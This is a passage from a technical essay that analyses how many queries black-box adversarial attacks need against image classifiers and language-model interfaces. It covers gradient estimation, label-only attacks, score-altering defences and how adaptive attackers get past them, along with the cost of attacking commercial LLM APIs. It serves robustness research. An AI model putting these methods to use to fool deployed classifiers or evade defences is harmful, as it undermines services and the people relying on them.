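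The exact gradient is of limited use for colour changes this large. A better white-box method, a version of projected gradient descent for sparse perturbations, reached 87.0 per cent, still well below Sparse-RS. A black-box attacker who recovered a sparse gradient perfectly would at best have the same gradient information as these white-box attacks.

ZORO also produces sparse perturbations, changing 0.73 per cent of an image's pixels on average, compared with about 0.3 per cent for Sparse-RS's 150 pixels. The two methods attacked different networks, so their query counts aren't directly comparable. Still, an attacker who wants to change few pixels has little reason to prefer ZORO, given its 2,950 queries and 90 per cent success rate.

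### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers report large improvements, but they use small images and often count steps instead of queries, so their results can't be used to update the ImageNet counts above.

*Refining Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimization at Ease* (2025) introduces R-AdaZO, a refinement of ZO-AdaMM. In an attack on one image from MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, ZO-AdaMM took about 15,500 steps to succeed and R-AdaZO took about 2,900, less than a fifth as many. Both numbers are still high for an image with only 784 pixels. If each step takes at least two queries, as a finite difference does, R-AdaZO used about 5,800 or more, enough to compute the full gradient seven times with one-sided coordinate differences.

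*Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes a less noisy gradient estimator, ZoAR, and tests it in a similar MNIST attack. With ZO-AdaMM's update rule, ZoAR succeeded in about a sixth as many steps as the plain estimator. Its advantage was smaller with R-AdaZO's update rule, probably because that rule already reduces the noise in the gradient estimates. The gains from the two papers therefore overlap, and multiplying them would overstate the progress. The comparison also omits a competing method, ReLIZO, because it didn't succeed within the budget, which is the extreme case of leaving out failed attacks.

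In 2026, Zarzecki and Arabas compared evolutionary algorithms and related search methods, mostly with their default settings. These methods maintain a population of 500 candidate perturbations for up to 500 generations, so an attack can use about 250,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, the size of the permitted change affected the outcome more than the choice of algorithm did. Most of the methods fooled the classifier on more than half of the images with an l∞ limit of 0.1 or 0.2, but almost all attacks failed with a limit of 0.01.

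Zarzecki and Arabas also average the number of queries over successful runs only. At the limit of 0.01, they report a mean of 1.0 for differential evolution, an evolutionary algorithm. But only 2.6 per cent of its runs succeeded, so if every failed run used its full budget, it used more than nine million queries per success. The Grey Wolf Optimizer never succeeded at that limit, and the table lists its mean as 0.0.

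## What deployed interfaces return, and how noise and defences change the count

The attacks counted so far mostly queried research classifiers whose scores had many decimal places. A public service may round its scores, list only the top few, add noise, re-encode the image or return just a label, and each of these changes what a finite difference measures.

### Rounded scores and the step size

If each answer can be off by up to σ, a one-sided slope along a random sign vector can be off by as much as

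2σ/h + hH/2

where H is an upper limit on the sum of the absolute values of all the second derivatives, as in ZORO's assumptions. If h is too small, rounding hides the change in the loss, and if h is too large, curvature distorts it. The best compromise is h = 2√(σ/H), which limits the error to 2√(σH).

Sparse recovery can magnify this error again. Even if the gradient is exactly sparse, the guarantee that Cai and colleagues give for ZORO allows a final error of about

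2τ√(σH)

where τ is about 10. Cai and colleagues use the same value for ZO-BCD with up to four times the usual number of measurements. For an illustrative H of 1, the floor depends on rounding as follows:

| Decimals in the score | σ | Best h | Largest slope error | Error floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.00005 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.0000005 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.014 |

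When scores are rounded to two decimals, the guarantee is uninformative for gradients shorter than 1.4, because an estimate of zero would also satisfy it. Many useful gradients are that short. For example, suppose the attack loss is the true class's probability, and it falls evenly from 0.9 to 0.5 over an l2 distance of 0.4, roughly the median distance to a mistake on Inception v3. The gradient then has a length of 1.

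Assuming an H of 1 is also optimistic. When outputs are given to two decimals, each query at the best h moves every pixel by 14 per cent of its range, and few networks are likely to stay nearly linear over that distance. If H is 100, the floor rises to 14.

However, the guarantee covers even worst-case errors, and rounding errors are usually more like random noise. If they are independent from one slope to the next, a least-squares fit of 100 derivatives to 790 slopes leaves an error of about a third of the typical slope error, rather than ten times the largest one. So sparse recovery may work well below the floor, but without a guarantee.

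Rounding does more harm when the classifier is confident. If the true class has a probability of 0.9999, a score rounded to two decimals stays at 1.00 until the probability drops below 0.995. That drop is over 40 per cent of the way to an even chance in log-odds, and small perturbations within that range don't change the returned score.

### How averaged estimates cope with noise

Averaged SP estimates have no error floor if the noise averages to zero. Noise in the slopes acts like extra crosstalk, which more directions can reduce. If each answer carries independent noise with variance v, the number of two-sided directions needed for a given cosine grows by a factor of

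1 + v/(2h²‖g‖²)

For example, if the gradient has length 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, an attacker using h = 1/255 needs about four times as many directions as without noise. With h = 5/255, the attacker needs only 13 per cent more directions than without noise, provided that curvature stays small.

Repeating a query to average out the noise is wasteful for this kind of attack, because querying a new direction averages it out equally well and also reduces the crosstalk. Random search benefits more from repetition, because it must determine after each trial which of two images is better.

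Averaging also tolerates systematic errors better than the sparse-recovery guarantee does. In the two-decimal case above, each slope is off by at most 0.14. Even if every error worked against the attacker, together they could cancel only about 0.11 of a dense gradient's length along its own direction. An average over enough directions would still point uphill for any dense gradient longer than about 0.11, whereas the sparse-recovery guarantee doesn't cover gradients shorter than 1.4. The comparison is a little unfair because pointing uphill is a weaker requirement than accurate recovery, but pointing uphill is what matters to an attacker.

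### Short lists and re-encoded images

Returning only the top few scores hinders targeted attacks more than untargeted ones, because the target class is usually missing from the list and the attacker has no score to raise. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues solved this in 2018 by starting from an image of the target class and moving towards the original image while keeping that class on the list.

Re-encoding sets a lower limit on h. Common image formats store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a perturbation of less than half a level disappears. Random signs suit this format because a shift of one level up or down survives unless the pixel is at the end of its range. If the service then shrinks the image by averaging 2 × 2 squares, the typical perturbation that reaches the network is half as large. The attacker can avoid this loss by giving all four pixels in a square the same sign.

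JPEG compression is more disruptive because it discards fine detail and its output changes in jumps as the input changes gradually, but it didn't protect the classifier that Uesato and colleagues attacked with SPSA.

### One bit per query

With label-only access, a small perturbation is informative only at the decision boundary. The margin is zero there, so one query after a small step along a direction u gives the sign of the slope g · u but not its size.

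If the attacker knows only the sign of each slope and not its size, reaching the same accuracy takes only π/2, or about 1.57, times as many directions. Averaging random directions, each multiplied by the sign of its slope, gives an estimate whose cosine with a dense gradient is about √(2q/(πd)), compared with √(q/d) for exact slopes. The 1,700 directions for Inception v3 would become about 2,700.

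The larger expense is getting to the boundary and staying there. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, proposed a method that repeats the following steps:

1. Start from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as the original blended with random noise.
2. Search along the line towards the original, halving the interval each time, to find a point just on the wrong side of the boundary.
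3. Query random points around it. Add up their directions, with a plus sign if the model is still wrong and a minus sign if it is right.
4. Move along the resulting direction, halving the step until the model is still wrong at the new point. Then return to step 2.

*PopSkipJump* (2021), which extends HopSkipJump to classifiers with random answers, states that HopSkipJump stops the binary search in step 2 when the interval shrinks to d^(−3/2) times the distance to the original image. For a 224 × 224 colour image, this takes about 26 queries per round. Step 3 uses 100 queries in the first round and more in later ones, so 1,000 queries are enough for about five rounds.

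The perturbation size in step 3 involves the same trade-off as h. The search never lands exactly on the boundary, so if the perturbations are too small, all the points have the same label. If they are too large, the boundary's curvature makes the estimate inaccurate. Chen and colleagues set the size to 1/d of the current distance to the original.

They tested the attack on 100 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50 classifier. The table shows the median distance between the original and the altered image after a given number of queries:

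| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, l2 | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Targeted, l2 | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |
| Untargeted, l∞ | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Targeted, l∞ | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

The untargeted attack therefore succeeds on at least half of the images within 5,000 queries under the distance limits common in score-based tests, which are 5 for l2 and 0.05 for l∞. Its predecessor, Boundary Attack, keeps or rejects random moves without estimating a gradient, and its median l2 distance was still 31.95 after 5,000 queries. Targeted attacks still need many queries when the interface returns only labels.

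### Sparse recovery from single bits

Compressive sensing also works with signs. Cai, McKenzie and colleagues (2020), in *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator*, assume that the attacker can ask which of two points has the larger loss. At a decision boundary, a label answers that question. Their method, SCOBO, collects m such signs yᵢ for random directions zᵢ and chooses the vector v that maximises

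Σ yᵢ(zᵢ · v) subject to ‖v‖₁ ≤ √s and ‖v‖₂ ≤ 1

The solution takes the same sum of signed directions as HopSkipJump's estimate, then shrinks every entry towards zero by a fixed amount, sets the smallest entries to zero and rescales the result. The length of the gradient g cannot be recovered, because doubling g would leave every sign unchanged.

The number of comparisons needed is proportional to

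s log(2d/s) / (η⁴δ₀²)

where η is the permitted error in the direction, and each comparison is right with a probability of at least ½ + δ₀. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons. In their synthetic tests, Cai and colleagues used 20s log(2d/s) comparisons per step, a setting meant to cope with one wrong answer in five. For a 100-sparse gradient on Inception v3, that setting would require about 17,000 comparisons, while exact slopes would require about 790.

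SCOBO's definition of s requires ‖g‖₁ ≤ √s ‖g‖₂. For a dense Gaussian gradient, this makes s about 64 per cent of d, so the formula gives no saving in queries.

The published tests of SCOBO include no classifier. Four synthetic problems had 500 coordinates and gradients with 20 nonzero entries, so each step used about 1,560 comparisons, roughly three times the number of coordinates. SCOBO reached more accurate solutions than Sign-OPT, a label-only attack that averages random directions. When the positions of the nonzero entries changed, Sign-OPT failed altogether, much as SPSA struggled in the comparison with ZO-BCD. SCOBO was also used to train controllers with 16 to 102 parameters for simulated robots, but these problems had no obvious sparsity, and the largest used 100 comparisons per step for 102 parameters.

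### Defences that change the scores

A defender can return misleading scores without changing the label. Random Logit Scaling (2026) multiplies the logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, by a random number between 0.5 and 10. AAA (2022) reshapes the loss so that its slope often points the wrong way. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that computes the network's derivatives for each input and picks scores that imply a misleading gradient, which adds about 15 per cent to the computing time.

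Javeri and colleagues compared these defences with random noise on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a budget of 1,000 queries. They report mean queries over successful attacks only. The table adds the queries that failed attacks used.

| Defence | Bandit success rate, l2 | Queries per success | Square Attack success rate, l∞ | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 760 | 99% | 120 |
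| Noise on the input | 12% | 7,900 | 81% | 420 |
| Noise on the logits | 13% | 7,300 | 64% | 670 |
| Random Logit Scaling | 4% | 23,000 | 47% | 1,200 |
| AAA | 3% | 29,000 | 43% | 1,400 |
| Gradient confusion | 1% | 106,000 | 31% | 2,300 |

These are large increases for an attacker who has to fool the model on a particular image. An attacker who can choose among images needs far fewer queries per success. Under gradient confusion, Square Attack's successes took 11 queries on average, so at least half of them took 22 or fewer. An attacker who gives up on each image after 22 queries therefore needs at most about 145 queries per success, close to the figure for the undefended model. Square Attack begins with a full-size perturbation, so it can succeed before it has used the altered scores, and the defence can't prevent those early successes.

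AAA did better than gradient confusion on a vision transformer for ImageNet, where Square Attack under an l∞ limit succeeded on 27 per cent of images against AAA and 34 per cent against gradient confusion. Gradient confusion also makes the scores less useful to honest customers. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, which amounts to moving 29 per cent of the probability from some classes to others. The total was 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling and 0.11 for input noise.

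It is unclear why the defence works as well as it does. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle between the true gradient and the misleading one was 25 to 28 degrees. An attacker who averages random directions needs only about a quarter more of them to make up for such an angle, far less than the increase in the table. Javeri and colleagues offer a proof that the defence slows gradient-estimation attacks, but it only raises an upper limit on the gradient that remains after a given number of steps, which doesn't force an attack to be slow. Under their second theorem, which is more informative, a random search with very small steps misjudges at least a share θ/π of its trials, where θ is the angle, or about 15 per cent at 27 degrees.

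### Attackers who know about the defence

Most defences look strong against attacks that aren't designed for them, so a fair test has to let the attacker adapt. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) tests AAA this way, using a version of Square Attack that switches between lowering and raising the loss whenever it gets stuck.

Their own defence divides the top class's lead over the runner-up into intervals. Within each interval, the reported lead jumps between an upper branch that rises with the true lead and a lower branch that falls as the true lead rises. With their settings, an attacker who makes progress by cutting the true lead from 7.59 to 7.50 sees the reported lead grow from 7.32 to 8.85, which looks like a setback.

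They tested four versions of Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with an l∞ limit of 0.05 and up to 2,500 queries. A WideResNet classifier kept the following accuracy:

| Attack version | No defence | Input noise | AAA, sine version | AAA, linear version | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Sometimes accepts a worse image | 36.4% | 53.1% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
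| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 61.9% | 60.9% |
| Reverses direction when stuck | 5.9% | 55.7% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 71.9% |

The 60.9 per cent accuracy that Fu and colleagues treat as their defence's worst case is weak evidence of how the defence would hold up against a strong attack. It comes from a simulated-annealing attack, which accepts worse images less and less often as it proceeds. This attack is weak on any model, and left even the undefended one with 58.1 per cent accuracy.

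The defence also depends on secrecy. As Fu and colleagues define the two branches, their values don't overlap within an interval, so anyone who knew the interval length and the point where the branches meet could tell which branch an answer came from and calculate the true lead. Random Logit Scaling has a similar weakness if the scores are precise, because multiplying all the logits by one factor leaves the ratios between their differences unchanged.

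Adaptive attacks can average out random noise in a defence's answers. Javeri and colleagues reply that their defence is deterministic, and averaging can't remove a fixed bias. This is correct, but it also undermines their test, because one of their two adaptive attacks averages ten answers to each query. A deterministic defence gives the same answer all ten times, so nine of them are wasted. On the vision transformer, the two adaptive attacks succeeded on 24 and 30 per cent of images, compared with 34 per cent for the standard attack.

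An attacker can also ignore the scores and use only the labels. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence does not affect label-only attacks, and the same is true of any defence that preserves every label. Altering the scores therefore cannot force an attacker to use more queries than a label-only attack needs. HopSkipJump's median l∞ distance on ResNet-50 fell from 0.057 at 1,000 queries to 0.017 at 5,000, and probably fell below 0.05 well before 2,500. If WideResNet is similar, HopSkipJump would fool it on more than half of the images within Fu and colleagues' query budget, while the best of the four attacks they tested fooled it on 39 per cent.

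### Detecting similar queries

Another kind of defence detects the attack from its sequence of queries. Gradient estimation submits hundreds of nearly identical images, so a service can compare each new image with recent ones and block an account that sends too many close matches. This also works against label-only attacks. Attackers can evade it by spreading their queries over many accounts, and it can wrongly block honest customers who submit similar images, such as successive video frames.

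Fu and colleagues note that detection forces attackers to use fewer queries, which is when sparse recovery would be most useful if gradients were sparse enough. A limit of 500 similar queries would rule out the 1,700 random directions for Inception v3 and the 790 measurements for a 100-sparse gradient. It would still allow the 100 or so measurements that a 10-sparse gradient needs, and many attacks that take directions from other models, since the Subspace Attack used a median of 96 queries.

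### Commercial services

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues carried out a targeted attack on Google's Cloud Vision service in 2018. The service returned scores for a varying number of top labels. These scores were not probabilities and did not add up to one. The attack showed that exact probabilities aren't necessary, but it provides little evidence about the success rate on a typical image or about later versions of the service.

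Ordinary prices and rate limits do little to stop the more efficient attacks. Chen and colleagues reported in 2019 that Google's service allowed 1,800 requests per minute, enough for 10,000 queries in under six minutes. Ilyas and colleagues quoted a 2018 price of $2.40 per thousand queries for another service. At that price, 10,000 queries would cost $24, and the Subspace Attack's 570 queries per success would cost about $1.40. These figures are years old, so a robustness assessment should use the service's current terms. But prices would have to rise a great deal before the difference between 790 and 1,700 queries mattered to a determined attacker.

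## Language models: discrete text and dense gradients

Simultaneous perturbation requires a model to accept an input in which every value has changed by a tiny amount. An image classifier accepts such an input, but a language model's text interface accepts only discrete text. An attacker using that interface must first determine whether they can measure a slope at all before asking whether the gradient is sparse.

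### Text can't be shifted slightly

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of, say, 100,000. A token can be written as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that token's position and zeros in the other 99,999. The model looks up each token's embedding, a learned list of perhaps 4,096 numbers, and computes everything else from these embeddings. The lookup is equivalent to multiplying the one-hot vector by the embedding matrix W, which has one row per token in the vocabulary.

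The loss varies smoothly with the embeddings, so anyone with the weights can compute its gradient. But an SP query would have to change every embedding value, or every one-hot entry, by a small amount h, and no text corresponds to the result. The smallest change a text interface allows is to replace, add or delete one token.

A gradient predicts the effect of such a change poorly. Suppose a vocabulary has six tokens with two-number embeddings, the current token is A, and the gradient of the loss with respect to its embedding is (2, −1). The derivative for each one-hot entry is the inner product of this gradient with that token's embedding:

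| Token | Embedding | One-hot derivative |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 1 |
| D | (−1, 1) | −3 |
| E | (2, 1) | 3 |
| F | (1, −2) | 4 |

The first-order estimate for a swap is the difference between two of these derivatives, so replacing A with F should raise the loss by 2. Suppose the loss has a second derivative of −3 along the second embedding coordinate. Lowering that coordinate by 0.01 would raise the loss by 0.00985, close to the predicted 0.01. But the swap to F lowers the coordinate by 2, and the curvature term subtracts 6 from the predicted rise of 2, so the loss falls by 4.

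Real token swaps are large in the same sense. Replacing an embedding with another of equal length at right angles to it moves the input at that position by 1.4 times that length. By comparison, an Inception-sized image with pixel values around 0.5 has a length of about 260, so the median adversarial change of 0.4 is 0.15 per cent of it. Attackers with access to the weights therefore tend to use the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then run the model on each candidate.

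### Each query tests too few swaps

A form of simultaneous perturbation works on text. The attacker chooses one alternative token for each of 20 positions, and a random sign at each position decides whether to use the original or the alternative. Multiplying the loss by a position's sign and averaging over many draws gives half the average effect of that position's swap. However, interactions between swaps act as noise that the attacker can't reduce by shrinking h. The attacker could instead measure the 20 swaps one at a time with 21 queries.

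With 20 positions and 100,000 tokens, there are 2 million one-hot coordinates and 1,999,980 possible single swaps, so those 20 swaps are a tiny fraction of the total. Compressive sensing saves measurements because each measurement depends on all the coordinates at once. A text query can hold only one token in each position, so it tests at most 20 swaps. Trying every swap once therefore takes at least 99,999 queries, while the s log(d/s) rule gives about 990 for a 100-sparse vector of this size.

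Query attacks on text can search over whole tokens without trying every swap, keeping the changes that raise the loss, much as random search does on images. They can also take candidate changes from another model whose weights are available. Neither approach depends on small perturbations or a sparse gradient.

### One-hot gradients are dense but lie in a small subspace

Even if a service accepted fractional tokens, sparse recovery in one-hot coordinates would be a poor choice. All six derivatives in the table are nonzero, and in a trained model a derivative would be zero only by coincidence. The token's embedding would have to be exactly at right angles to the gradient, as an embedding of (1, 2) would be here.

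The six numbers are far from independent, though. Because C's embedding is the sum of A's and B's, C's derivative must be 2 − 1 = 1, and the derivatives of A and B determine all the others in the same way. At full size, the one-hot gradient at position i is

Gᵢ = Wgᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient with respect to that position's embedding. Gᵢ has 100,000 entries but lies in a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions. Over 20 positions, at most 81,920 numbers determine all 2 million derivatives.

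This is the earlier distinction between a sparse vector and one that merely lies in a known subspace. If the embeddings were random Gaussian vectors, the entries of Gᵢ would be normally distributed, and the 100 largest would account for only about 1.3 per cent of its squared length. Trained embeddings are less regular, so the real share could be higher, but the lookup itself does not make it high.

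An attacker who knew W could use the subspace to reduce the number of measurements from 2 million to 81,920, a factor of 24. But someone who has a model's embedding matrix usually has its other weights too and can compute the gradient without queries. An attacker on a closed model knows only that such a subspace exists.

The influence might instead be concentrated on a few positions. This often seems plausible, since replacing "not" in a film review can reverse its meaning and replacing "the" rarely does. But these are whole-token swaps, and a position where swaps matter a lot can still have a small gradient. Studies of fine-tuning don't settle the question either, because they deal with sensitivity to a model's weights rather than to the tokens in a prompt. *Dominant-Layer ZO* (2026), for example, argues that a single layer dominates a kind of fine-tuning based on SP estimates. A developer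 could check whether a few tokens dominate by running one backward pass per prompt and comparing the squared lengths of the gᵢ.

Suppose that only three of the 20 positions matter. The one-hot gradient then has 300,000 nonzero entries, and estimating it takes about 569,000 measurements by the s log(d/s) rule. The attacker can find the three positions with about 20 queries by altering each position in turn and measuring the loss, but still has to choose among 100,000 tokens at each of the three.

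### What the main interfaces return

All of these methods also need a loss the attacker can observe. Some services return log-probabilities for each token the model writes and for the most likely alternatives, which would give an attacker score access. The attacker sees a target token's score only if that token is among those returned, as with image services that list only the top few classes.

OpenAI offers log-probabilities on some models. *Create a model response*, the reference for its main interface, lists them as an optional extra. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for them unless the reasoning effort is "none", meaning that the model answers without first writing out hidden reasoning. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have this setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't.

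Log-probability output has been unreliable even in models that support it. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, users found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, the most they requested in that test, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a server error when asked for more than one. In a later test, GPT-5.4 returned 20 alternatives, but its smaller version returned an error.

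Google has reversed its policy on log-probabilities. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, and told developers that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". By April 2026, users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* were reporting that requests that had worked the day before now failed on the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews. Hsiao's account that the Pro models stopped returning log-probabilities with version 3.0 is therefore right about the outcome, but the previews did return them for a while.

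That summer, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, whether this was a bug. The reply was that the behaviour was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reply to LossFunctionary, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, gave the same explanation for their absence from Google's newer interface. In October 2026, Google's *Generate content with the Gemini API* still listed the option, with up to 20 alternatives per token, but didn't specify which models support it. Sending a test request to a particular model is therefore more reliable than trusting the parameter list.

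Anthropic documents the most restrictive access of the three. *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface use Claude. The layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field of the response empty.

| Model | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
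| Gemini 3.X | No longer returned |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Returned, according to a user in August 2026 |
| Claude, through the compatibility layer | Always empty |

Because of OpenAI's split, an attacker might be able to use GPT-6 Luna as a guide to GPT-6 Astra. Attacks on image classifiers have saved many queries by taking directions from reference models, but how well this would work between these two models would have to be tested.

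### Counting sampled answers

When the interface doesn't return log-probabilities, the attacker has to count repeated answers. How well this works depends on settings such as temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so repeated answers reveal little more than a label, although Google describes even this setting as "mostly deterministic".

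On Claude 4.7 and later models, Anthropic's compatibility layer rejects any temperature below 1. At temperature 1, tokens appear with roughly the model's own probabilities, so an attacker can in principle estimate those probabilities by counting how often each token appears. But the same models accept only 0.99 for the setting that drops the least likely tokens, which means sampling considers tokens from the most likely downwards until their probabilities add up to 99 per cent. A token with a probability of 0.1 per cent will often fall outside that group and never appear, however many times the attacker asks. The attacker can't detect small increases in its probability until it enters the group.

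Hidden reasoning adds another source of variation. The model can reason differently each time it receives the same query, so its final answers can differ even if each one follows predictably from its reasoning. A count over many queries also averages over the reasoning, as the attacker wants, but a single answer carries little information.

### Images sent to language models

Many language models now accept images, and image inputs are continuous except that pixel values are rounded to whole numbers. The attacker can shift every pixel by one or a few levels and observe how the output text changes. The 2026 study of attacks on text-recognition models estimated gradients this way, using random directions.

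Interfaces do little to block the perturbation. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* states that the model keeps an image's original dimensions by default unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels, and that the service rejects images of more than 30,000 patches instead of shrinking them. If a patch covers 32 × 32 pixels, the largest permitted image has about 92 million values. Google accepts PNG files, which store pixel values exactly, and sets no limit on resolution, although a low-detail setting may discard some of the perturbation. An attacker who can choose the image's size would pick a small one, since large images use more tokens.

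The missing scores are a much greater obstacle. In the Inception v3 example, about 1,700 random directions are enough under an l2 limit of 5. Suppose the loss is the probability of one answer, its gradient has length 1, and the probability is near one half. A single sampled answer then has a variance of 0.25. With a perturbation of 5 levels out of 255, the noise formula from the previous section multiplies the number of two-sided directions by about 326, so the attack needs about 554,000 directions, or 1.1 million queries.

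Making 1.1 million queries would be expensive but feasible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At 200 input and 50 output tokens per query, the total would be about $5,000. The lowest usage tier listed allows a million tokens a minute, so the queries would take under five hours. With exact scores, 1,700 one-sided queries would cost less than $8 and take under half a minute. The actual figures for a vision-language model could be quite different. The estimate takes its gradient and distance from an old image classifier, and a model that reasons at length would use far more than 50 output tokens per query.

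The noise also removes most of what sparse recovery could save, because CoSaMP can subtract crosstalk but not sampling noise. Here the noise in each slope has about 325 times the variance of the slope, so each derivative has to be large enough to detect above the noise. A 100-sparse gradient would take about 815,000 directions, more than the 554,000 that plain averaging needs. The break-even point falls from about 245 nonzero derivatives to about 68.

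An attacker might do better by grading each answer on its similarity to a target sentence and using the grade as the loss, which gives more than one bit of information per answer. Label-only methods designed for random answers, such as PopSkipJump, are another option. Both work without log-probabilities, but neither makes the gradient sparser.

### Fine-tuning billions of weights with two evaluations per step

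The strongest reason to expect simultaneous perturbation to work on language models comes from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a particular task. This normally uses backpropagation, which needs several times as much memory as running the model. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, replaced backpropagation with SP estimates. Their method, MeZO, is SPSA applied to the weights, with normally distributed numbers in place of random signs. It stores only the random seed for these numbers and regenerates them when needed, so it takes about as much memory as running the model. With MeZO, one 80-gigabyte processor could fine-tune a model with 30 billion weights, compared with 2.7 billion with backpropagation.

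On a sentiment task, MeZO raised the accuracy of a model with 13 billion weights from 58.8 to 91.4 per cent, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 92.0. Malladi and colleagues also applied it successfully to a model with 66 billion weights. By the formulas for random directions, the method should hardly work, because one estimate in the 13-billion-weight model has a cosine of about 0.000009 with the gradient. If the gradient stayed fixed, averaging all 20,000 estimates in a run would raise the cosine to only 0.001.

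In its headline result, MeZO came within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning, or beat it, on seven of eleven tasks. That count uses the best of three versions of MeZO for each task. The version that tunes all the weights reached the same standard on six. The gap was wide on some of the other tasks. On CB, a small inference task, the best version scored 69.6 per cent, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 83.9. *Addax* (2024) likewise describes MeZO as slower to converge and worse in final performance than methods that use true gradients.

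### Flat directions, not sparse gradients

Malladi and colleagues attribute the success to the shape of the loss. The penalty on SP steps is roughly the sum of the curvatures over all directions divided by the largest curvature. They call this ratio the effective rank and argue that it is small.

For example, suppose a loss over a million weights has curvature 1 in every direction. Its effective rank is a million. If it instead has curvature 1 in only ten directions and 0.00001 in all the rest, the curvatures sum to about 20, and the effective rank is also about 20. An SP step moves the weights mostly in irrelevant directions, but this does little harm in the second case because the loss is nearly flat along most of them. The method then needs about 20 times as many steps as exact gradient descent, rather than a million times as many.

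None of this requires a sparse gradient. Each of the ten curved directions can involve every weight, and the gradient then generally has no zero entries.

The explanation fits one of their experimental findings well. Tuning far fewer weights did not make MeZO substantially faster, as it would have if the slowdown were proportional to the number of weights. But the low effective rank is an assumption. Malladi and colleagues say that measuring it for a large language model would take too much computation, and they rely on earlier measurements of other networks. Their theorem also has a strong condition, which is that the curvature bound must hold over a ball whose radius is at least √d times the length of a typical step, or about 114,000 times for 13 billion weights.

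The starting point of the search also matters. MeZO worked only when the training examples included a prompt that made the task resemble the text prediction the model had already learned. The theory accordingly assumes that the model has, in effect, already trained on the task for many steps.

*Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation, based on how a training step on one example changes the model's output on another. To first order, this change depends on the inner product of two gradient vectors. SP training uses the inner product of their projections onto a few random directions instead. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such projections approximately preserve inner products whatever the original dimension, so the error depends on the number of directions and the size of the model's output.

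These two explanations seem complementary to me. The projections explain why a step has roughly the right first-order effect, and the flat directions explain why it can be long enough to be useful.

*Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning of LLMs in Learnable Low-Rank Subspaces* (2026) stresses instead that the variance of the estimate grows with the number of perturbed weights, and attributes slow and unstable training to this growth. The variance does grow this way, and Malladi and colleagues derive the same formula, but how much it slows training depends on the curvature of the loss in the directions the errors push the weights.

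Some successors to MeZO use a kind of sparsity. *Sparse MeZO* (2024) perturbs only a selected subset of the weights and reports higher accuracy and faster convergence than MeZO, though it still falls short of ordinary fine-tuning. The method selects the weights before taking any measurements, so it doesn't need to recover unknown positions from a few slopes. Its success shows that some weights are better to perturb than others, which can be true even when the gradient is dense.

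Compressive sensing would be awkward at this scale. For 13 billion weights and a 100-sparse gradient, ZORO's table of random signs would have about 1,900 rows and 24 trillion entries, or 3 terabytes at one bit each. ZORO could store seeds instead of the table, but CoSaMP would then have to regenerate the table for every multiplication.

### What carries over to inputs

MeZO's success doesn't make text inputs easier to attack by simultaneous perturbation. Someone fine-tuning a model can change each weight by as little as they like and read the loss exactly, but an attacker who sends text to a closed model can't do either.

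MeZO also saves memory rather than evaluations. Its runs on the larger models took 20,000 steps, compared with 625 for ordinary fine-tuning. Each step evaluates the loss twice on a batch of examples, so a run takes at least 40,000 evaluations, four times the usual budget for attacking one ImageNet image. On a smaller model with 350 million weights, MeZO took 100,000 steps.

MeZO can learn from coarse feedback. Malladi and colleagues trained the smaller model to maximise its accuracy directly, without using the probabilities. Accuracy barely changed on the sentiment task (92.7 per cent, compared with 93.3) but fell from 94.3 to 68.6 per cent on a question-classification task. Even this feedback is finer than what an attacker who sees only answers gets when working on one input, because accuracy over a batch of examples can take many values, while the attacker sees only whether the answer has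 changed.

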